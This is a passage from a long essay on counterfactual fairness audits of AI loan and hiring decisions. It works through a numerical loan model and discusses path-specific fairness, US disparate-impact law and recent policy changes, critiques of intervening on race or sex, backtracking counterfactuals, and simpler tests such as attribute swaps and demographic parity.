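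The path-dependent definition is less precise than the calculation above because it holds whole variables fixed and cannot separate two paths that meet in one variable. Another member of group 1 has four years in the job, earns 30 thousand a year and scores 38 points. If only the tenure paths are inadmissible, the calculation above gives this person 48 points after a change of group, and the refusal stands. Under the path-dependent definition, no variable is held at its recorded value, because income lies on a tenure path. The result therefore also includes the direct pay gap, and the score rises to 52, which counts as a flip.

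In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) have the modeller mark individual variables as resolving. A variable is resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way that the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. Every path through a resolving variable is acceptable, and every other path counts as unresolved discrimination. If the auditor marks tenure as resolving, only the direct pay gap is left. The lender's AI still fails because that path changes 8% of decisions about group 1, although it doesn't flip this applicant's refusal.

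Kilbertus and colleagues also define proxy discrimination, which starts from the opposite presumption that all paths are acceptable except those through a variable the modeller has marked as a proxy for the attribute, such as a name. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of the mobile game Candy Crush, which appears in a model only because playing it helps to indicate a person's sex. The auditor tests for proxy discrimination by intervening on the proxy, for example by changing the name on an application. This is easy and requires no theory of what it would mean to change the applicant's race.

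The presumption determines how variables that nobody has discussed are treated. Suppose the lender adds the applicant's postcode to the score, and group influences where people live. The path through postcode counts as unresolved discrimination until somebody justifies it, whereas it counts as proxy discrimination only once somebody objects to it. Kilbertus and colleagues show that records alone are not enough to determine whether an attribute has an influence that no resolving variable accounts for. Marking a variable as resolving or as a proxy is a matter of judgement, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) places these situation-dependent judgements at the centre of the method.

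Marking variables lets a lender, a regulator and an applicant argue about tenure without agreeing on every arrow in the graph. But marking a variable as resolving accepts every effect that passes through it, including the effects of past discrimination. Suppose that managers dismiss members of group 1 first when business is slow, and that this accounts for one of the two missing years of tenure. Correcting for that year alone gives the applicant six years, 36 thousand and 48 points. If the direct pay gap is inadmissible as well, she scores 52 and the AI approves her. An auditor who had marked tenure as resolving would have calculated a score of 47. Splitting tenure into parts with separate causes solves this, but a lender whose files contain only the number of years lacks the data to do it.

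Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) describes a way to apply the chosen division between fair and unfair paths when making the decision. The system corrects the variables that the attribute influences along unfair paths, removing only the unfair part of their information. A lender who treated the tenure paths as fair would add 4 thousand to the applicant's income and still refuse her, with a score of 47 points. The correction preserves what is particular to her, such as a tenure one year longer than her group's average. Deleting the income field would lose some of that information.

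The drawback is that the system needs to know the applicant's group and treats two people with identical files differently if their groups differ. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) proposes an alternative for a graph shaped like the loan model, with one forbidden path through a first variable and permitted paths through a second. The alternative is to infer the fair hidden causes and build the predictor on those. This doesn't remove the drawback in the loan model, because calculating the applicant's pay noise from her file requires knowing her group.

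### Changes that ought to matter

An AI that refuses everyone passes all the narrower tests, as it does the test of full counterfactual fairness. A lottery that ignores the file also passes them, as long as the auditor holds the draw fixed with the rest of the noise.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues define explainability in *Position* (2026) by the same two requirements that a gate needs, and add that the response to a relevant change should be predictable and meaningful. Which changes are relevant depends on the decision. For example, a medical AI should respond to a patient's sex if the risk of a disease differs by sex. Binkyte and colleagues argue that a causal graph lets a designer suppress unacceptable paths and keep legitimate ones.

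Correcting an applicant's recorded income is a simple way to test whether the AI's decision responds as it should. Suppose a member of group 0 has six years in the job and a recorded income of 34 thousand, which gives a score of 46 and a refusal. A payslip then shows that the true income is 38 thousand. With the corrected record the score is 50, and the AI should approve. This test needs no causal model of the world, because the correction changes only the record.

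Correcting an applicant's recorded tenure can give a different result from changing her actual tenure. If the refused applicant had already been in her job for seven years and a clerk had typed five, correcting the record would leave her pay at 33 thousand and give her a score of 47. If she instead worked two more years, her pay would rise to 39 thousand and her score would be 53. An audit therefore has to state whether it is testing a correction or an intervention.

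The expected response also has to come from outside the AI. If the auditor expects an approval at 53 points because the AI approves everyone above 50, the AI cannot fail the test. The auditor could instead base the expectation on the lender's written policy or on the repayment records of people with similar jobs and pay. The expectation should also account for the direction and size of the change. An extra thousand a year in pay need not reverse a refusal at 43 points, but it should never turn an approval into a refusal.

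An AI can respond to relevant facts but do so less often for one group. In the loan model, two more years in the job would reverse 10 of every 12 refusals in group 0 but only 8 of every 24 in group 1, whose members start further below the threshold. An auditor who pooled the two groups would find that the extra years would reverse half of all refusals, and would miss the difference between the groups.

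### Who supplies the list of permitted reasons

A lender who writes the list of admissible paths can decide the applicant's case by accepting tenure as a legitimate reason. An auditor should get the list from someone with authority over the decision and settle it before seeing any results. For hiring in the United States, much of that authority lies with Congress and the courts. In their causal fairness analysis, Plecko and Bareinboim use "business necessity", a term from American employment law, for variables that may legitimately transmit an effect of group membership.

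The term belongs to the law of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court established this liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to performance in the job, and both had a disparate impact on black applicants and employees. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, a claim now goes through three steps:

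1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In audit terms, a successful business-necessity defence makes the path through the practice admissible, and an equally good alternative makes it inadmissible again. The reason for this approach is that employers need some freedom to select for ability even when ability is unevenly distributed.

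The legal test is based on practices and group rates, so it can reach a different result from a path calculation. Suppose it were applied to the loan, where the approval rates are 4% for group 1 and 52% for group 0. *The Future of Disparate Impact* (VerBruggen, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a gap is large enough if one group's rate is below four-fifths of the other's. Somebody who objects to the tenure term might propose dropping it and approving everyone who earns at least 38 thousand. The rates would still be 4% and 52%, because tenure also determines income, so this alternative would fail at the third step even though the tenure paths change 32% of decisions about group 1.

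The federal government has changed its position on which reasons to permit. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and instructed all agencies to give enforcing it low priority. For lending, it gave agencies that enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act 45 days to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact. The order left the statutes in place, but it instructed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability.

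On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, issued an opinion on hiring. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional and that disparate impact may be used only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Under the opinion, an employer can show business necessity if a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumed to be job related. It also requires a worker who proposes an alternative to prove that it would work just as well, taking cost into account.

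The federal guidelines of 1978, which were still in effect when the opinion appeared, are much stricter. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the employer has to validate it, and the documentation has 19 to 34 "essential" requirements, depending on the type of study. Under this rule, a path through a hiring test is inadmissible until the employer has justified it, as with unresolved discrimination. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the path is admissible unless the test has no plausible connection to the job, which is closer to the presumption behind proxy discrimination.

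The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that a strict standard pushes employers to choose by race. In its example, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The same argument counts against an employer who corrects files by group, as in Chiappa's method. The Office regards even race-neutral measures as intentional discrimination if they are meant to alter the racial balance, and a correction by group is not race-neutral.

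Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed" and argued that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination. *Griggs* supports them, since the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk that the company intended to discriminate. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. These facts are a reason to doubt the lower courts' finding, but the Supreme Court's stated reasoning did not depend on doubting it.

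The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also holds that employers should not be held responsible for disparities they did not create, and it criticises EEOC rules that encourage them to consider discrimination by others. On that view, a path through a mediator such as tenure stays admissible even if earlier employers discriminated. Kusner and colleagues want to remove this kind of inherited bias, so the two sides could disagree about the applicant even if they agreed on every equation in the loan model.

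For now, an employer in the United States faces more than one list. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). VerBruggen notes that it does not bind private plaintiffs and that a future administration could rescind it. A law-firm article on Mondaq adds that workers can still sue, and that California, Colorado, Illinois and Texas are among the states filling the gap in enforcement. One pending case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns a black man over forty who applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's AI screening platform and received only rejections. An audit that follows the opinion could clear a system that a court later finds unlawful. The auditor should record which list applied and when, and repeat the audit under any other list a court might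 use.

VerBruggen proposes a narrower list for hiring algorithms. A challenger would have to show that the algorithm relies on factors with no reasonable relationship to the job, or that it turns job-related factors into proxies for protected characteristics. His example is an algorithm that scores degrees from historically black colleges oddly low compared with degrees from other colleges of similar quality and selectivity. An auditor could test for this by replacing the college on an application with a comparable one and changing nothing else. If the score rises, the employer would have to explain why, perhaps by showing that the first college is weak in the subject the job requires.

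## Whether race or sex can be intervened on

The loan audit moves the refused applicant to group 0 by replacing one equation. Some critics argue that this step has no definite meaning when the groups are races or sexes, and that the 57 points it gives her therefore have no definite meaning either.

An older objection was practical. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and no experimenter can assign people a race. Pearl, the philosopher Clark Glymour and others replied that a cause can be real even if nobody is able to manipulate it. The newer objection would stand even if somebody could run the experiment:

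1. A counterfactual test of discrimination has to change a person's category while the rest of the person stays the same.
2. A social category consists partly of the features that causal models list as its effects.
3. Changing the category and keeping the rest therefore doesn't describe a definite situation.

### The steps of the objection

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law and sociology at Yale, argued in 2019 that most tests for discrimination treat discrimination as the effect of a protected attribute on a decision, and look for it by comparing people who differ only in that attribute. As Alvarez and Ruggieri summarise her criticism, such comparisons ignore the attribute's influence on everything else. For example, a test may compare a woman who earns 35,000 with men who earn the same, as if her sex had not affected her salary.

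A structural causal model avoids that mistake, because changing the applicant's group also changes her tenure and income. But it still holds fixed her noise terms and every equation except the one for group. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to keeping those equations, because modularity, their term for the autonomy of structural equations, requires the variables to be separate things.

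Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. If a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, modularity implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple while "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. They argue that Sunday Mass is instead part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, which they call a constitutive relation. Unlike a cause, which comes before its effect, a constitutive feature makes something what it is at a given moment. For example, a water molecule that loses a hydrogen ion becomes a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

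Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. The usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions case has an arrow from sex to choice of department, but they argue that men's greater tendency to apply for mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. If sex were only a bodily trait, like attached earlobes, an admissions officer who disliked one sex might be irrational or unkind, but discrimination law would have no special wrong to address. The wrong depends on how society treats people with that trait, so a model that separates sex from this treatment leaves out what makes discrimination objectionable.

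This argument is stronger against some audits than others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual exceptions are easy to imagine, such as a Catholic who rejects the Pope, because one person's exception doesn't change what the category means. Moving a single applicant to group 0 also doesn't change what either group means. The argument is stronger against an audit that separates admissible from inadmissible paths, because that audit has to combine one group's tenure with the other group's pay. If short tenure is part of what it means to belong to group 1, the applicant's 57 points when everything changes together are easier to interpret than her 47 points when only the direct pay gap changes.

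Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, support the conclusion by asking what race would have to be for an audit to change it. They consider three views:

- Biological essentialists define races by inherited features such as skin colour. An audit could change such features, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this view as scientifically outdated.
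- Racial sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change.
- Social constructivists hold that historical events and political power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense cannot be varied separately from the fight against injustice.

Their treatment of constructivism is the least convincing part. Citizenship is also a social creation, yet it makes sense to ask how a bank would have treated someone if they had been a citizen of another country. Constructivism does give a good reason to doubt that changing someone's race would be a small change.

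### A changed name and a changed life

Changing the name on a CV is a well-defined intervention, and the qualifications can stay the same. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan varied the names on job applications to test for racial discrimination by employers. Employers may still react to anything the name suggests, including social class, so the result is the effect of a name and not of race alone. An auditor who reports it that way avoids most of the objection that race cannot be intervened on.

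It is much harder to say what the refused applicant's whole life would have been like in group 0. The loan model keeps her U_J at 1, but in that life she would probably have had different schools, friends and managers, and it is unclear what having the same luck would mean. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask how a modeller can know which facts about a person do not depend on the category. If the category is race, she might also need different parents, and it is doubtful whether the counterfactual would still be about her. The loan model still gives her exactly 57 points, because its equations settle all these questions by assumption.

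### What the replies concede

Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers can intervene on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race, so researchers first need a theory of the category. That is a fair objection to a study that claims to measure the effect of race, but an auditor can specify which signal to change, such as a name, a photograph or a box on a form. However, changing such signals does not test the effects of a person's history. The lender's AI receives neither the applicant's group nor any direct signal of it, so an auditor who tested only signals would find nothing wrong with the decision to refuse her.

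Another reply treats the category as shorthand for several separate causes. In the loan example, these might be the order in which managers dismiss staff and the way they set starting pay. An employer could change either practice, so the question of what the applicant's file would have looked like under group 0's treatment has a fairly clear meaning. But the audit will miss any practice that the auditor leaves out. The causes may also be hard to separate. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, point out that census features such as birthplace, ethnicity and race often define each other.

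The third reply is that the model is a convention. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe it as a view of the problem that the people involved have agreed on, and they treat whether it is the true model as secondary. The applicant's seven years and 43 thousand are then a standard for choosing whom to compare her with, rather than a claim about how her other life would have gone. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that several models may describe the same data, and a lender and a refused applicant have opposite interests in choosing between them. Kasirzadeh and Smart usefully ask designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and why they keep some features of a person fixed.

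A gate that relies on an applicant's life history probably needs the third reply. The gate can justify holding a decision under an agreed standard of comparison, but it should not be used to tell the applicant that she would have earned 43 thousand.

### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri's counterfactual situation testing puts such a standard into practice. It adapts situation testing, a legal method that compares how a decision-maker treats similar people from different groups. For each woman in a set of loan decisions, the ordinary version finds the k women and the k men whose files are most similar to hers. It then subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's:

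Δp = p_women − p_men

Alvarez and Ruggieri count any positive difference as potential discrimination and use a confidence interval to check whether it could be due to chance. For each woman tested, the counterfactual version uses the same women for comparison but selects the men whose files most resemble the one she would have had as a man.

The choice of comparison group can determine the result. In the loan model, the AI refuses everyone with five years in the job, regardless of group, so matching people to the applicant on her actual tenure would show no difference. Her counterfactual tenure is seven years, and the AI approves everyone in group 0 with that tenure, so the counterfactual version would show a difference of 100 percentage points.

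Alvarez and Ruggieri tested both versions on 5,000 invented loan applicants, including 1,712 women, whose salaries and balances they generated with a built-in penalty for women. They also used the law-school survey from Kusner and colleagues' experiment, with their own admission rule, which weighted college grades at 60% and the admission test at 40% and accepted 2.3% of applicants. The table shows how many cases each version flagged with 15 people in each comparison group, and in brackets how many of those were statistically significant.

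| Data and group tested | Counterfactual version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented loans, women | 288 (272) | 55 (44) |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 256 (244) | 33 (28) |
| Law school, women | 78 (43) | 77 (57) |

A higher count does not show that a test is more accurate. In the loan cases that only the counterfactual version flagged, the bank refused 92% of similar women, but also 99% of men with similar files. It refused only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterfactual selves. Whether these women have a valid complaint depends on whether the bank may rely on salary and balance even though sex influences both. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that testing for indirect discrimination in a setting already known to be biased can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. They treat a flagged case as initial evidence, which the bank can answer with a business justification.

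The results also depend on the categories the modeller recognises. Among non-white women in the law-school data, the counterfactual version flagged 8 cases when it required separate evidence of race and sex discrimination, and 130 when it treated non-white women as a single category. Most of the additional cases failed the separate test for sex because race accounted for nearly all the difference.

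Alvarez and Ruggieri also report that their method finds discrimination where counterfactual fairness finds none. On the loan data, a version that adds the woman and her counterfactual self to the comparison groups flagged 44 such cases. The bank refused nobody in the men's groups, which included the counterfactual selves. Changing sex did not change the decision in these cases, so the bank must have approved the women too. A gate that reviews refusals would therefore gain nothing from them. The method's confidence intervals are more useful to such a gate, because they help to show whether a changed decision reflects a wider pattern. Of the 376 refusals that became approvals when sex changed, 241 were statistically significant with 15 neighbours.

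### Backtracking counterfactuals

A backtracking counterfactual can be used without intervening on the applicant's group. It keeps all the equations in the structural causal model, rather than replacing one, and looks for different starting conditions (values of the noise terms) that could have led to a different result. The method comes from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022). *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that changing the noise terms does not count as an intervention, because it represents uncertainty about their values.

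Intervention and backtracking can give different results for the same supposition. Suppose the refused applicant had earned more than 33 thousand. An intervention on income leaves her tenure at five years. Under backtracking, the higher income must come from a change in her tenure, her pay noise or both. The table uses the five-valued noise and keeps her in group 1.

| Supposed income | Intervention on income | Backtracking |
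|---|---|---|
| 38 thousand | 5 years, 48 points, refused | 6 years, 50 points, approved |
| 40 thousand | 5 years, 50 points, approved | No answer, because nobody in group 1 can earn this much |

*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) identifies impossible suppositions like the one in the last row as a limit of the method. Another limit is that backtracking may change variables unrelated to the supposition.

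Backtracking can also give several answers to the same question. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a model in which X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z, with observed values X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Intervening to set Y = 3 gives Z = 3. Backtracking from Y = 3 also gives Z = 3 if the whole difference in Y comes from a change in U_Y, but it gives Z = 4 if the difference comes from a change in X, and Z = 3.5 if the two contribute equally.

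To choose between these answers, the modeller has to specify how likely each alternative noise value u\* is, given the actual noise u. This distribution, P_B(u\* | u), usually favours values close to the actual ones. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Combine P(u) with P_B(u\* | u), and keep only the pairs in which u fits the facts and u\* fits the supposition.
2. Add up the probabilities over u to get a distribution over u\* alone.
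3. Run the unchanged equations on u\*.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider intervention the right way to predict what would happen if someone followed a lender's advice to raise their income by $5,000 to get a loan. They consider backtracking better suited to diagnosis, where the question is what would have had to be different for another outcome to occur.

### Opportunity and effort

Bynum and colleagues use backtracking to test for discrimination without changing anybody's race or sex. They ask what would explain a different outcome for people as they actually are or could be. In their example, an employer hires anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority, so only minority candidates need to be qualified. They define a person's opportunity as the range of circumstances that lead to an outcome, and effort as the size of the change required. Because no equation changes, they don't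 need to assume modularity.

By this measure, group 0 has much more opportunity than the other group in the loan model, because many more of the possible noise combinations lead to approval for its members.

Sometimes no AI can pass such a test. In simulated hiring data, Bynum and colleagues made one qualification unequal across age groups and counted it as part of people's opportunity. None of their models passed, and they point out that even random decisions would fail. They found the same with a sample of 5,000 law-school records when they counted the admission-test score as part of opportunity. People approved at random still differ in their scores, so the process that produced the difference has to change. A gate using this test would hold every decision, whichever AI made it.

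Even when an AI could pass, the measures are hard to apply to a single refusal. Counting noise combinations gives only each group's approval rate, so every refused member of group 1 gets the same result, whatever else is in their file. The effort measure uses the file, but it can miss the effect of group. The applicant's nearest approval is at six years in the job and an income of 38 thousand, and it is the same for a member of group 0 with an identical file.

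The difference reappears if the auditor compares her with a member of group 0 who has the same noise, because that person scores 57 and needs no extra effort. But this comparison assumes that staying in a job a year longer than one's group average means the same thing in both groups. Critics of intervention reject a similar assumption. Bynum and colleagues let whoever applies the method choose a fair baseline for an individual.

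## How the audit differs from simpler tests

A counterfactual audit requires a causal model that somebody has to build and defend, so a lender may prefer a simpler test. The table shows the results four alternatives would give in the loan example, where the decision changes from refusal to approval in the full audit.

| Test | What it needs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute swap | A group field and a way to rerun the AI | The AI still refuses her, on 43 points |
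| Group statistics | Past decisions and each applicant's group | The AI approves 4% of group 1 and 52% of group 0 |
| Nearest-change explanation | A way to rerun the AI | The AI would approve her at 40 thousand a year |
| Interventional analysis | The effects of an action across a population | The AI would approve 52% of all applicants under do(A = 0) |

### Attribute swaps and a hiring audit

An attribute swap changes one field in the input record and reruns the AI. It detects only direct use of that field. In the loan model, the AI never reads group, so swapping group changes no decision.

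A swap can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the lender adds 14 points to the score of everyone in group 1, which cancels the total effect of group. The applicant now scores 57 and gets her loan. She would also have scored 57 as a member of group 0, so the corrected AI is counterfactually fair. But swapping her group label removes the 14 points without changing her tenure or income, so the approval becomes a refusal.

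*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) extends the swap to a list of fields. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, and the paper's AI Bias Firewall (AIBF) treats every other field as merit. It scores each candidate twice, once as recorded and once with every listed field set to the favoured group's value. It flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This requires two queries per decision and no causal model.

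Barach had no access to commercial hiring systems, so he trained simple classifiers to stand in for them. One used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and its listed fields were sex, race and being over 40. On 14,653 test records, AIBF flagged 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% were refusals that would have been approvals. One woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. The other classifier predicted low-risk COMPAS ratings, and its only listed field was race. AIBF flagged 2.7% of its decisions.

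The size of the score change identified the flagged census decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership alone. But the same two scores determine both the size of the change and the flag, so this result doesn't show that AIBF finds discrimination by any independent standard. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes would uncover 55% of the candidates who lost an approval because of the listed fields. But the two scores already identify all of these candidates, who account for less than 1% of decisions. Oddly, most of the flagged census decisions were approvals that became refusals, even though the second score is supposed to give everyone the favoured group's values.

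An earlier version of AIBF measured bias as the share of a score's total attribution that came from protected fields. This measure did worse than chance at finding changed decisions (AUC 0.265) because it ignores how close a candidate is to the threshold.

Barach acknowledges that the audit misses proxies nobody has listed. Correcting every flagged census decision raised women's approval rate from 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the four-fifths threshold. He attributes the remaining gap to fields such as education and working hours, which he had classed as merit but which correlate with the protected attributes.

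A longer list would not turn AIBF into a counterfactual audit. If the loan auditor lists tenure and sets it to group 0's average of six years, the applicant scores only 45, because her income stays at 33 thousand. If the auditor also lists income, every applicant has the same file and gets the same decision. The auditor needs the tenure and income equations to work out what this applicant's file would have contained.

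### Group statistics and demographic parity

An outsider who can't run the AI can often still obtain a lender's decisions and the applicants' groups, and use them to compare approval rates. This comparison can reveal a disparity, but it can't show which refusals depended on group. In the loan model, half of the refusals in group 1 depended on group, and the rest would have happened anyway.

The result also depends on which decisions the auditor pools. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which one vendor's AI screened 4 million applications for 1,700 positions. The bias did not appear in the overall averages. When the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the AI disadvantaged their group.

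The usual statistical standard is demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. They first prove that a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity. The proof averages the counterfactual fairness equation over the records in group a. The left side becomes group a's actual distribution of predictions, and the right side the distribution the same people would have had in group a′. If the noise is independent of group, the right side is also the actual distribution in group a′, so the two groups have the same distribution of predictions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the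 Berkeley case, assuming no confounding.

An auditor can use this result as a simple first check. If noise is independent of group and approval rates differ, the AI cannot be counterfactually fair, whatever the equations are. The check doesn't work for audits that allow some causal paths from group to decision. For example, an AI that added only four points for group 1, to cancel the direct pay gap, would pass an audit that accepts tenure as a legitimate reason, even though it would approve 12% of group 1 and 52% of group 0.

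The dispute is about the converse, whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any prediction that satisfies demographic parity and define the person's noise to be the prediction itself. An intervention on group leaves the noise unchanged, so the prediction is also unchanged and counts as counterfactually fair. They call this causal model trivial and acknowledge earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. They say their result applies when the analyst is free to choose the model.

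Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects that step. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, accepts the first result for the simplest kind of model. But he argues that the second treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. His counterexample has one measurement X, normally distributed in each group, and a prediction that states how many standard deviations X lies from the group's mean:

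Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

This prediction has the same distribution in both groups. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on how strongly a person's value of X in one group correlates with the value that person would have had in the other. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, so the correlation can't be estimated from records or experiments.

The AI that adds 14 points for group 1 has the same problem. It approves 52% of each group, and under the loan model no decision depends on group. Now suppose everyone's noise has the opposite sign in group 0, so a person who would stay longer than average in group 1 would stay for less time than average in group 0. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this model predicts the same records and the same average effects of every intervention as the loan model. Yet 24 of the 25 noise combinations give a different decision when group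 changes. The corrected AI approves the applicant on 57 points, but in group 0 the applicant would have had five years and 33 thousand, and the AI would have refused them. The alternative model is far-fetched, but equal approval rates can't rule it out.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether the analyst may choose the causal model to suit the prediction. An auditor who has to defend a model of how applicants' files arise may not do so, and Silva is therefore right about audits. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction is still a useful warning, because a lender who can choose the causal model after choosing the AI can make any AI with equal approval rates pass.

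Their own experiment also shows that methods with equal rates across groups can treat the same person differently. On the law-school data, they compared the methods of Kusner and colleagues with two simple ones that convert each student's position within a group into the same position in the whole population. The simple methods had typical errors of 0.919 and 0.921, against 0.936 for the method that infers a student's knowledge. All three satisfied demographic parity, but the knowledge-based method ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently from the other two, so a student near the cut-off could be admitted under one method and rejected under another.

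### The smallest change that reverses a decision

The applicant may care less about her group than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people just that. In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The method starts from the actual record x and searches for a nearby record x′ that gives the desired score y′. It does this by minimising

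λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the AI's scoring function and d measures the distance between the records. The search increases λ until the score is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each field by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the field typically varies, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few fields.

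In the loan model, the median absolute deviation is one year for tenure and 5 thousand for income. The applicant needs seven more points, which is a distance of 1.4 if only her income changes and 3.5 if only her tenure changes. The income change is smaller, so the explanation is that the AI would have approved her with an income of 40 thousand. This is true, but it doesn't include group, which isn't an input to the AI. A fairness audit starts from a particular change and checks whether the decision stays the same, whereas this method starts from a different decision and looks for a change that produces it.

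A nearest-change explanation can reveal that an AI uses a protected attribute. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on law-school data and looked for the nearest changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. For the two Black students, these included changing their race to white. For the three white students, only the admission-test score changed. The researchers warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

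They give two reasons for not using a causal model. First, explanations can help people find mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one field need not come with a mistake in another. Second, they consider accurate causal models difficult to build and to explain to the public, though they accept that such models may help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

The first reason is sound for checking records but not for giving advice. If the applicant's income stayed at 33 thousand, she would need three and a half more years in the job to reach 50 points. In the loan model, her pay would rise as she stayed, so she would need less than a year and a half.

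### Dawid's objection to counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid has a more basic objection, that nobody needs individual counterfactuals to choose between actions. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) consider a treatment with which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% without it. If a doctor can't distinguish between the patients, treating all of them produces the most recoveries.

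Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl also want to know how many patients the treatment would save and how many it would harm, meaning those who would recover only without it. A trial alone puts the share saved between 28% and 49% and the share harmed between 0% and 21%. In one of their examples, further data on patients who chose their own treatment fix these shares at 49% and 21%. A cautious doctor who treated only if benefit was more than three times as likely as harm would then treat nobody, and 21% of patients would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

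Their argument is convincing if the aim is to maximise recoveries. Someone who thinks that harming a patient is worse than failing to help one might accept fewer recoveries, and *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) calls the choice of what to value highly subjective. It also points out that when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach generally leads to more deaths.

The objection applies to much of what a lender does. A lender can choose between two scoring rules by comparing the approvals and repayments each would produce, without asking what would have happened to any particular applicant in another group. A gate on future actions can work the same way, as the interventional gate CIVeX does.

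An audit of the applicant's refusal is meant to determine whether her group was a cause of a decision that has already been made. A population's approval rate under do(A = 0) can't settle that. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) separates the effects of causes from the causes of effects, and gives legal cases about responsibility or blame as examples of the latter. For these he thinks some form of counterfactual logic appears unavoidable. Yet in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he describes the idea that algorithmic fairness needs a counterfactual understanding as a possible danger. The two positions are compatible if the danger lies in using counterfactuals to design policies, where interventional effects are enough.

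Dawid's work still limits what an auditor can claim. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) argue that counterfactual answers about the causes of effects are partly arbitrary, and that more knowledge of the problem can reduce this arbitrariness but usually can't remove it. Dawid and Senn make an exception for fully deterministic systems that somebody completely understands, where both the actual and the counterfactual outcome are predictable. This exception covers the lender's scoring rule but not the applicant's working life, so the arbitrariness in the loan audit lies in the world model.

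## When data cannot settle the counterfactual

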